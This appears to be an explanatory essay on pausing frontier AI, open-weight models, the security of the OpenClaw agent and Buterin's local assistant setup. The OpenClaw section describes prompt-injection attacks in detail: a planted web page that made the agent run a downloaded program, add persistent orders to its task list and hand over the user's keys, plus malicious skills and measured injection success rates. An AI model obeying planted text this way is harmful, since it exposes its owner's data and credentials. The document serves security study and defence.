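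*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei compared this wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

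Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. It aimed to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue in the meantime and make up for some of the delay.

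Six weeks matter in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The blog's author still believes the company moved something, because its investor prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

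Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would restrict capability rather than the pace of development. In the newspaper's view, safety laws have become more likely since the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November elections. The new Congress meets in January, and for now the slowdown is voluntary.

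### Why open models make a slowdown harder

Each additional developer is another party that can refuse to slow down, or agree to and then cheat. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty.

Open-weight models increase the number of possible developers because anyone who downloads one can train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The original developer can't recall the downloaded copies. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Amodei says he has never wanted a ban on open-weight models. But in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he wrote that it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their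 use.

The industry hasn't settled the matter. In late July dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, urged Washington not to restrict open models. Willison (2026) compares their letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared four days later with the signature of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A person could sign both without contradiction, but would have to explain how to pace frontier development when open models follow so closely behind.

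Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that such figures usually measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. How long the follower will take to reach today's frontier is a forecast, and could be quite different. Comparing release dates also understates the gap. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, and adds two months to the American lead for that reason.

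Volunteers could in theory train a model together over the internet, without a company. This is difficult because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and home connections are far slower than the cables in a data centre. Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained this way, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10²³ operations for this model. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many.

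Epoch has also estimated that training runs conducted over the internet were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Even if both rates continued, closing a thousandfold gap would take about five years. So in the near term, the followers who could undo a slowdown are mostly companies with their own data centres. Their governments could regulate them if they wanted to, but many of the strongest are in China.

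### A six-month pause with followers four months behind

Suppose the leading companies pause development for six months, and followers start four months behind. If we measure progress in months of the leaders' normal work, the leaders start at 0 and the followers at −4. Without the pause, the leaders would have reached +6 after six months.

If followers advance on their own at their usual speed, they catch up after four months and finish at +2. If they can only copy what the leaders have already released, they also catch up after four months, but then have nothing left to copy and stay at 0. In an intermediate case, they might continue at half speed after catching up and finish at +1.

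| How followers advance | Position after six months | Who is ahead | Delay to the world's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By themselves, at full speed | +2 | Followers, by 2 months | 4 months |
| At half speed after catching up | +1 | Followers, by 1 month | 5 months |
| Only by copying | 0 | Nobody | 6 months |

The pause delays the best model in every case, even though the leaders lose their lead. If followers need help from the newest models even to catch up, they would move at half speed from the first day and reach only −1. The leaders would then keep a one-month lead, and the best model would still be delayed by the full six months.

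The leaders could instead keep training but delay releases. If they publish nothing for six months, they reach +6 in private while followers who only copy stop at 0. The gap grows from four months to six, and the public gets longer to test each model before its release. But the leaders' own models become more powerful as fast as before, so the delay doesn't reduce the dangers inside the companies.

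The most accurate row depends on how much followers rely on the leaders' work. The best evidence concerns Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models. ChinaTalk estimates that they are about seven months behind the leaders on average, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Followers also save money by using methods that others have proved and by buying training data after the price has dropped.

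Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

On the other hand, Beren argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Followers can do this training themselves, so they wouldn't stop when the leaders did. Beren's company also distils models, which gives him direct experience of the method and a reason to defend it.

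The likely result therefore falls somewhere between full speed and pure copying. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down considerably and probably keep its lead over China. I trust the direction of that conclusion more than the estimated number of months, which rests on a rough conversion from computing power to ability and on scarce evidence about distillation.

### Whether spreading models limits power

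Supporters of open models reply that a slowdown run by a few companies would itself be dangerous. Kumari reports that Altman himself names the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, along with the loss of human control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is the worst arrangement, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy rules would crush new companies and suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competition to established ones.

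Open models give people an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the American share of tokens fell from around 70% to nearly 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged $0.14 per million input tokens for one of its models, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. A company that raises its prices or closes accounts will lose customers to such rivals, and it can't take away a model someone has already downloaded. This competition does much less to restrain a company that keeps its most powerful model for its own use.

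Slowing the leaders can also spread power. The followers gain ground in every row of the table, so a pause would bring the best open models closer to the frontier. Amodei's export controls and measures against distillation would counter that effect and hold back some of the models people run at home. Buterin's cut in computing power would apply to leaders and followers alike and leave home computers running. That makes it the easiest of the three proposals to reconcile with user-controlled AI, though it is probably the one governments are least likely to accept.

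The conflict is sharpest over a model that one person could use to do serious harm, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in hospital software. Giving everyone a copy keeps its maker from being the only one with that power, but it also lets a single malicious user do the damage. If open models trail the leading ones by four months, hospitals have about that long to repair their systems after a company first builds such a model. A pause gives them more time only if it also slows the developers who are catching up, or if the leading companies pause before they build the model.

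## OpenClaw: a user-run agent that outsiders could direct

A downloaded model only produces text until someone connects it to tools. OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that does this, became the best-known agent of early 2026. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People install it on their own hardware, often a small desktop computer. By 3 February it had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. Two months later Buterin called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

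Users give OpenClaw its tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can read and change files, browse the web, manage a calendar, send messages and run commands on the computer. It keeps notes about its user in a memory file, and every half hour it checks a list of standing tasks. Users choose the language model separately, and DefectDojo's *Hackers Paradise* lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and local models as options. OpenClaw may therefore run on a user's own computer while the model runs in a company's data centre.

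Users can also add "skills", which are text files, often with small programs attached, that tell the agent how to do a particular job, such as buying tickets from a certain rail company. Most come from ClawHub, a public registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, although by June far fewer new ones were appearing each month than in the spring.

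### Why outside text could direct it

The weakness David C described affects everything OpenClaw reads, because web pages, emails, other people's messages and the text of skills all reach the model together with the user's request. OpenClaw marked some outside text as untrusted, but McCauley and colleagues found that the marking covered only certain sources and was easy to bypass. Otherwise, the model had to distinguish text in a web page from its user's requests. This was still true in June, according to *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* (2026), research by the security company Imperva that Security Boulevard reposted.

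OpenClaw built its standing instructions for each conversation from text files on the user's disk, and the agent could edit those files. Someone who tricked the agent once could therefore rewrite its instructions for every later conversation. The agent never asked for approval before using a tool, and its commands could access the whole computer unless the user had turned on a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs). It kept the keys to the user's other services in a plain text file. A notice during setup warned that the system was insecure, but several unsafe options were on by default.

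Users also installed skills from ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one and nothing distinguished a company's official skill from an imitation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts had published at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, 677 of them from a single account. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts. Once installed, the malicious skills stole saved passwords, access keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

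Attackers can steal private data through an agent that has access to it, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder, but an agent that books trains has all three because it needs the user's calendar, the rail company's website and a way to pay.

### The HiddenLayer demonstration

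On 3 February, McCauley and his colleagues at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published a demonstration they had run on their own copy of OpenClaw. They asked the agent to summarise a web page in which they had planted instructions. The agent downloaded a program from their server and ran it without asking anyone.

The program then added instructions to the agent's list of standing tasks. From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server every half hour for new orders and carried them out. The researchers used these orders to make it hand over the user's stored keys. Closing the conversation didn't stop this, because the agent reread the altered list at the start of the next one.

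The attack showed that a stranger who had never touched the computer could gain lasting control of the agent through one ordinary request from its owner. It did not show how often such attacks would succeed, because the researchers wrote the page, chose the model and reported the case that worked.

### Where the 15% figure comes from

Press reports have also credited HiddenLayer with finding that about 15% of OpenClaw's skills contained malicious instructions, but HiddenLayer's post does not include that figure. The mistake may come from Buterin's April 2026 post, which quotes several criticisms of OpenClaw and gives the 15% figure as a separate item shortly after the demonstration.

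The figure seems to originate with Gen, the company that owns Norton and Avast. On 4 February, Gen (2026) announced that its researchers had found malicious instructions in nearly 15% of the skills they had seen. Corrons (2026) repeated this a day later in *How to use OpenClaw safely*, on Gen's website. Neither text states how many skills the researchers saw, how Gen chose them or what it counted as malicious. The announcement also launched a Gen product that scans skills, so the company had a reason to prefer an alarming number.

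Other companies and researchers made their own counts in early 2026. *ASTELD* includes Koi Security's audit and a wide scan by Bitdefender, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* adds a figure for the first week of February. *ClawdPwned* is an academic audit of ClawHub. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covers ClawHub and other marketplaces.

| Count | Result | What it measured |
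|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Malicious skills |
| Gen | Nearly 15%, sample not given | Skills with malicious instructions |
| Bitdefender, first week of February | About 17% | Skills with malicious behaviour |
| Bitdefender, wide scan | At least 824 of about 10,700 (8%) | Malicious skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 of 2,556 (2%) | Skills judged likely malicious |
| Snyk | 76 of 3,984 (2%) | Confirmed malicious content |
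| Snyk, same sample | 13.4% | At least one critical security problem |

Snyk's two results differ because they use different definitions. The count that includes skills with dangerous flaws, whose authors may be honest but careless, is about seven times as high as the count that excludes them. The percentage also depends on the date, because one account can post 677 skills, and its arrival or removal changes the percentage overnight. Corrons notes that many malicious skills reappeared soon after they were removed.

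Gen's 15% is therefore plausible for a few days in early February, but it isn't a reliable estimate for ClawHub in general. Even the lowest figure is bad, because someone who installed ten skills at random would have an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if 2% were malicious, and an 80% chance if 15% were. Real users don't choose at random, and Xiong and Zhang found that a tenth of the skills received 47% of all downloads. This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the attackers were inflating download counts.

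### Repairs, and tests since

The maintainers responded quickly. According to Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*, version 2026.1.29 fixed a flaw that let attackers run commands on Macs and another that let them escape the sandbox. The maintainers also fixed a flaw that could give an attacker full control of the computer after the user clicked one link. After the campaign on ClawHub, they began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many companies' virus scanners.

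*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day, and matched 472 of them to a specific fix. So many advisories suggest poor code, but they also suggest that the maintainers look for flaws and disclose them.

Securonix cites a finding that 78% of the OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet were running versions from before these fixes. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 internet-reachable installations between 27 January and 8 February.

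Scanning skills is difficult because a malicious skill may contain no harmful code, only English sentences that the agent will follow. By June, ClawHub displayed verdicts from three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two security specialists then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the verdicts. Each scanner had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed a closer look. These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), also from June, still describes public marketplaces as flooded with fake skills.

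Tests of the agent itself also found weak defences. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) summarises one study in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), added defences lowered the success rate of attacks by about ten percentage points and were least effective against hidden instructions, the kind HiddenLayer had used.

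The most recent measurement, from October, is in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tested whether planted text could get OpenClaw to save an attacker's instructions where they would affect later conversations. It used 30 cases for each of five targets: skills, the memory file and three other files that shape the agent's behaviour.

| Model running OpenClaw | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average over the five targets |
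|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 57% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 77% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 87% | 81% |

In most cases the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Researchers designed these attacks to succeed, so they don't represent what users typically encounter, and newer models may resist them better. Still, eight months after HiddenLayer's demonstration, planted text could change OpenClaw's lasting instructions more often than not.

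### Possession without control

OpenClaw's users had much of what advocates of user-controlled AI ask for. They owned the computer, could read the program's code and choose its model, and could switch it off. They had no OpenClaw account that a company could close. But anyone whose text the agent read also had some chance of directing it, and could then use everything the owner had connected to it.

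Many owners didn't have privacy either, because they used remote models. Imperva's researchers recorded OpenClaw sending a model provider a location that a user had shared in a chat. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of these users, but the number is probably large because the most capable models don't fit on a small desktop computer.

Switching to a local model would keep the data from the model provider, but it wouldn't have stopped HiddenLayer's attack if the local model also acted on the planted text. A malicious skill could still send files to its author. Buterin calls much of the open-source local AI community "completely and utterly cavalier" about privacy and security, though he blames the surrounding culture more than OpenClaw's own team.

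### The same weakness in company-run agents

Company-run agents are open to prompt injection too. Three of the four models in the October test run on their makers' servers, and planted text succeeded against each of them in more than half of the cases. Other agents also use skills. Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, built a scanner for the skills that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex use. They cite research in which 26% of 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability, though a vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious. 1Password's *From magic to malware* warns that the problem will spread as more agents adopt a common format for skills.

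Where an agent runs affects how much damage an attacker can do and who fixes the flaw. An attacker who hijacks a cloud agent may not reach the files on the user's disk, but the email, calendar and bank card she connected may be worth more to a thief. The company that runs a cloud agent can update it for every user in an afternoon, whereas thousands of OpenClaw owners were still running old versions. But cloud users depend on the company to notice the problem, and they can't restrict the agent beyond the settings the company offers.

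McCauley and colleagues argue that OpenClaw failed because its designers treated security as optional, and that agents aren't inherently insecure. David C sounds more pessimistic about prompt injection, but the two views are compatible because all of these writers favour fixed limits outside the model, such as a sandbox or requiring a person to confirm risky actions.

*AutoRedClaw* offers some evidence that the software around a model affects how often these attacks succeed. With GPT-5.4, planted text changed the agent's main instruction file in 70% of cases on OpenClaw and 40% on NemoClaw, a related agent program. For skills, the rates were 40% and 13%. The improvement was smaller with Claude and DeepSeek, and some of it could be due to chance because each target had 30 cases.

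## Buterin's laptop assistant of April 2026

Two months after the OpenClaw demonstration, Buterin described an assistant he had built for himself in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He wanted to see how far he could get while treating privacy and security as non-negotiable and keeping the model, files and tools on his own laptop. He means the setup as a starting point and warns readers not to copy it and assume that it is secure.

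Running the model locally protects his data from AI companies, but not from search engines, planted text or a backdoor. He also worried that the model might accidentally send private information to the wrong person. Much of the setup deals with these other dangers.

### How the parts fit together

The assistant uses Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. A program called llama-server loads the model and runs in the background, handling requests from other programs on the laptop. Another program, pi, turns the model into an agent by giving it tools. OpenClaw's developers built their agent around pi too.

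When Buterin asks for a fact, the agent can first search a folder on his laptop that holds a copy of Wikipedia and manuals for the software he uses. This works offline and keeps the question from reaching any search engine. If the answer isn't there, the agent uses SearXNG, a tool that passes a query to many search engines at once. Those engines still receive the query, and in April he hadn't yet hidden where it came from.

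He does most of this inside a sandbox created with a program called bubblewrap. Programs he starts there can see only the files in one folder and any others he has listed, and he decides which services on the laptop they can contact. So if planted text hijacks an agent that is writing a flashcard app, the agent can't read his tax records. Some other agent programs monitor for malicious activity as it happens, which Buterin thinks is useful but not enough, because an attack may be over before the monitor detects it.

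The agent has to send the email through a messaging program that Buterin wrote. The program needs no approval to read his email and his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app, or to send messages to Buterin himself. If the agent tries to write to anyone else, a window opens and the program doesn't send the message until Buterin approves it. The program enforces this rule outside the model, so a hijacked agent can't skip the approval.

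The agent still has every part of Willison's lethal trifecta, so it could leak part of a private message by putting it in a search query, which needs no approval. Buterin suggests letting only agents without internet access read his messages, but he describes this as a possible extension, not something he had built.

Local programs can also be more exposed than their owners think. In *Building a Privacy-First AI Lab* (2025), a blogger describes believing for six months that his home setup was private, until he inspected the network traffic and found that Ollama, a popular alternative to llama-server, was accepting connections from every device on his home network. Buterin's server accepts requests only from programs on his laptop.

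### Whether a model fits in memory

A model runs fastest if all of its parameters fit in memory that the graphics processor (GPU) can read directly. The space they need is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.5 35B takes up 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for releasing models, but the GPU in Buterin's Nvidia laptop has 24 GB of memory. Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its parameters more coarsely.

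| Bits per parameter | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 GB | 244 GB |
| 8 | 35 GB | 122 GB |
| 4 | 17.5 GB | 61 GB |
| 2 | 8.75 GB | 30.5 GB |

At 4 bits per parameter, the 35B model fits in 24 GB and leaves 6.5 GB for the text it is working on and other overhead. At about 5.5 bits, it would fill all 24 GB. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 would have to go below 1.6 bits to fit, so it can't realistically run on that laptop. The overhead matters in practice, because Ollama failed to fit the 35B model onto the same GPU where llama-server succeeded.

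Rounding makes a model less accurate. In *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study of local models, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone. It answered 42.5% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 40.5% at 8 bits and 38% at 4 bits, each with a margin of about two points. The average time per question fell from 92 seconds to 37, so users may well accept the lower accuracy.

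In May Buterin reported a more extreme case, a 2-bit version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 that runs in 90 GB, according to COINTURK's *DeepSeek V4’ün 2-bit sürümü yerel AI ile Ethereum gizliliğini güçlendirebilir*. The smaller "Flash" edition has 284 billion parameters, which would take up 71 GB at exactly 2 bits each. The other 19 GB presumably goes to overhead and to some parameters that the developers rounded less coarsely.

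### Speed on three machines

Buterin's April post compares two laptops with the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. The AMD laptop and the Spark have unified memory, which the main processor and the GPU share.

| Machine | Memory for the model | 35B, tokens per second | 122B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 | 24 GB | 90 | Too large to run |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
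| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything slower than 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth using, and he considers 90 ideal. None of the three machines reaches 50 with the larger model. An agent might write 10,000 tokens during a task, which takes just under two minutes at 90 tokens a second and more than nine minutes at 18.

Speed depends largely on how fast the processor can read the model's parameters from memory, because it has to read them again for each token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB a second. If a model occupied 17.5 GB and needed all of it for every token, that chip could produce at most 31 tokens a second. The data-centre chips that Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe read 4,800 to 8,000 GB a second. Many recent models reduce the amount of reading with a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters.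 For example, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters but uses at most 20 billion of them at a time, although the machine still has to store them all.

Speed also depends on software, so better programs can improve on Buterin's April figures without new hardware. The 2-bit DeepSeek model ran at 35 tokens a second on Apple hardware but at only about 7 on AMD's, COINTURK reports, and Buterin called for proper support for several manufacturers' chips. He also said that a new tool still in development ran models on his 5090 about twice as fast as llama.cpp, the software behind llama-server.

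### Requiring approval from both the human and the model

Buterin proposes, as a general rule, that both the human and the model must approve risky actions. People are sometimes absent-minded or fall for tricks, and few study databases of past scams. Models make mistakes too, and attackers can design text to fool them. Buterin hopes the two fail in different ways. The human could still overrule the model, but only with much more effort or after a delay.

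Buterin tried this with a scam email. The model refused to send it the first time. The second time it only warned him to reconsider, so the confirmation window was the remaining safeguard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model and the human each approve 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful actions, a tenth of the rate for either alone. An attacker who can try 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

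Their errors probably aren't independent, though. A well-forged invoice is more likely than a clumsy one to fool the model, and more likely to fool the human too. So the second number in the multiplication should be the share of harmful actions the human approves among those the model has approved. If that share is 50%, both fail in 5% of cases. The errors would be even more closely linked if the human relied on the model's summary of what it was about to send.

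Habitual approval may do more damage. For example, after approving forty harmless messages in a week, a user might click "approve" on 80% of requests without reading them. If she also misses 10% of the harmful actions she does read, she approves 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% of all harmful actions.

| Situation | Harmful actions the human approves after the model has | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
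| Independent errors | 10% | 1% |
| The same tricks often fool both | 50% | 5% |
| Habitual clicking | 82% | 8.2% |
| No human check | 100% | 10% |

A confirmation window therefore works best if it appears rarely. Letting the agent message its owner without approval saves time and makes the remaining requests easier to take seriously. Requiring approval from both the human and the model also blocks more harmless actions. If each wrongly stops 5% of them, together they stop almost 10%.

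Buterin would apply the same rule to an Ethereum wallet, except that he thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. This was advice to developers building such wallets, and his post doesn't report a trial. The limit is daily, so a hijacked agent that nobody noticed for a month could lose $3,000.

He also wants limits on the number of payments, their amounts and any data attached to them. Transactions on Ethereum are public, so a spending limit alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from using them to leak information. The agent might pay someone 47 cents and then 12 cents, for example, to reveal the first four digits of a passport number.

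### What the laptop couldn't do

In one demonstration, the model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km. The correct figure is 2,768 km, almost nine times as far. A traveller would notice this mistake but might miss a similar one in a table of a hundred distances.

The model programmed well when the task was familiar. It wrote a flashcard app and a working game of Snake at the first attempt. Buterin then asked it to write a cryptographic function in Vyper, a language for smart contracts. The function had to turn a message into a point on a particular mathematical curve. He kept trying to get the model to fix its mistakes, then went back to writing the code by hand. He eventually gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's cloud model, which solved it on the first try. He concluded that the model on his laptop isn't powerful enough to code independently.

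He was more positive about tasks with clear limits, such as transcription, translation, summaries and spelling checks. Much weaker laptops than his, and some phones, can do these well. Local transcription has an advantage because it can use private notes to guess which technical term a speaker meant. For research, he found that pi with a search tool gave better answers than a specialised local program. That result is weak evidence because he tested only one question and had a language model judge the answers.

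In his post, Buterin calls local AI "far from powerful enough" for many of his most important tasks and includes a section on how to use remote models carefully, so press claims that he had left cloud AI entirely are wrong. Ideally, he writes, a local model would decide when to query a stronger remote one and would word the query to reveal as little as possible about him.

By October he had built a version of this, which he called "paranoid mode". According to CoinGape's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Builds Privacy-Focused AI Agent* (2026), a local Qwen3.8 model rewrites his prompts before they go to a remote model, and he can pay for the calls anonymously. All the agent's internet traffic now goes through Tor, a network that hides where requests come from. This closes the gap he had left in April. He tested it by asking for the best vegan restaurants in Tallinn and said it was "getting quite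 usable", although conversations took noticeably longer to start.

### How far laptop models trail

Buterin is an expert who chose his own tasks, so his experience may not be typical. Epoch AI compared models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The small models matched what the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a South Korean model from July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, but by August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 85%.

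Epoch warns that the real gap may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to models on gaming GPUs, Epoch's range would become roughly one to two years. The private tests are also imperfect, because some use outside companies to run the open models, and faults in those services can lower their scores.

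Larger memory helps, and the models that fit in it have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the leading open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. But these scores are for the full-precision models running in a data centre. The May 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop only after developers round most of its weights to about 2 bits, so the copy people run probably scores lower. The comparison also allows speeds as low as 5 tokens a second, a tenth of Buterin's minimum.

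Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the broadest test, with more than 20 local models and about a million questions. Half the questions were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and most of the others required reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The memory figures below are calculated with the formula above at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Questions answered successfully |
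|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 71.3% |

In 2023 the best local model scored only 23.2%. The researchers' headline figure for local models is 88.7%, but reaching it requires picking the best of the 20 or more models for each question. A user can't do this reliably without already knowing which answer is right.

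The chat results also make the local models look better than they are. A local answer counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, which is an open model and was not the strongest available. Local models did much worse on questions with a known correct answer. At least one local model succeeded on 99% of chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but on only about 41% of reasoning questions in the same field.

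Each of these questions needed only one reply, but an agent works in several steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. In a small additional test of agents, MiniMax-M2.5, a 2026 model running on a 128 GB Mac, completed 14% of general-assistant tasks and 38% of command-line tasks. Qwen3-30B, close in size to Buterin's model, completed 6% of the general-assistant tasks.

MiniMax scored only about two points higher in a data centre, though it ran eleven times faster there, so the low scores have little to do with running locally. They may partly reflect the agent software, since the far larger Qwen3-235B completed only 5.5% of the assistant tasks even in the data centre. The researchers call the test a sanity check because it had just 245 tasks. Even so, the results fit Buterin's finding that a laptop model can answer a question well but fail at a long job.

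Reviewers reached similar conclusions in the autumn of 2026. Windows Central's *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI* describes getting Qwen3.8 27B running in about five minutes on a new Nvidia-based laptop. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* is enthusiastic about local agents and claims that a 128 GB machine can run models that rival GPT-4, which is a useful capability, although GPT-4 dates from 2023.

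### What it costs, and who can't afford it

Epoch AI put the price of a suitable gaming GPU at just under $2,500, without the rest of the computer. A $20-a-month cloud subscription would take more than ten years to cost that much. A $200-a-month subscription would take about a year, but it provides better models than one GPU can run. *Conversations-32* estimates that hardware to match a $2,400-a-year Claude subscription would cost about $250,000. Spread over five years, that is roughly twenty times the price of the subscription. This rough estimate assumes the user wants to replace the best cloud service, not merely transcribe meetings.

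Electricity costs little by comparison. In the Stanford test, the Mac's GPU used about 6.6 kilojoules for each command-line task with MiniMax. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand such tasks would cost about 55 cents.

*Sunday Smiles* (2026), from the opinion site Hot Air, describes how one of the site's writers runs local models on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory and uses a cloud model when he wants deeper analysis. The local models watch about 50 accounts on X, flag stories and transcribe videos. He says this work would have cost him a lot in the cloud. But he needed a cloud model to help him set it up, and he thinks 99% of people can't replace ChatGPT at home as promised. The percentage is a guess, though his list of jobs suited to local models closely resembles Buterin's.

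A simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues supports dividing the work this way. Small local models answered the questions that a sorting program classed as within their ability, and a large cloud model answered the rest. When the program was right 80% of the time, costs were 59% lower than when the large model answered everything. But the program sorts questions by difficulty, not privacy, so a hard question about the user's health would still go to the cloud.

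Many people can't afford even the local half of this arrangement. Tom's Guide recommends models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for computers with 8 to 16 GB of memory, and warns that these models handle complex tasks poorly. Windows Central describes models of 30 billion parameters or more, the size Buterin uses, as "workstation territory". People with ordinary laptops therefore have to choose between a weak assistant that keeps their data on their own computer and a strong one that sends it elsewhere.

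Buterin suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop pool money with friends to buy one powerful computer and connect to it over the internet. Five people could share a $2,500 GPU for $500 each, though they would have to wait for one another at busy times. They would also have to trust whichever friend keeps the machine, since that person could read everyone's requests unless something like a TEE prevented it.

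## Private remote inference in attested hardware

A company that runs a stronger model in a data centre can usually read its users' requests. If the remote machine has a trusted execution environment (TEE), the user's device can encrypt a request so that only this protected part of the machine can decrypt it, and the operator sees only encrypted text.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a system of this kind, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Stanford's Hazy Research group described another, Secure Minions, in May 2025. It pairs an AMD processor with a data-centre GPU, Nvidia's H100. Hazy Research released it as a prototype for measuring speed and warns that nobody has audited the code.

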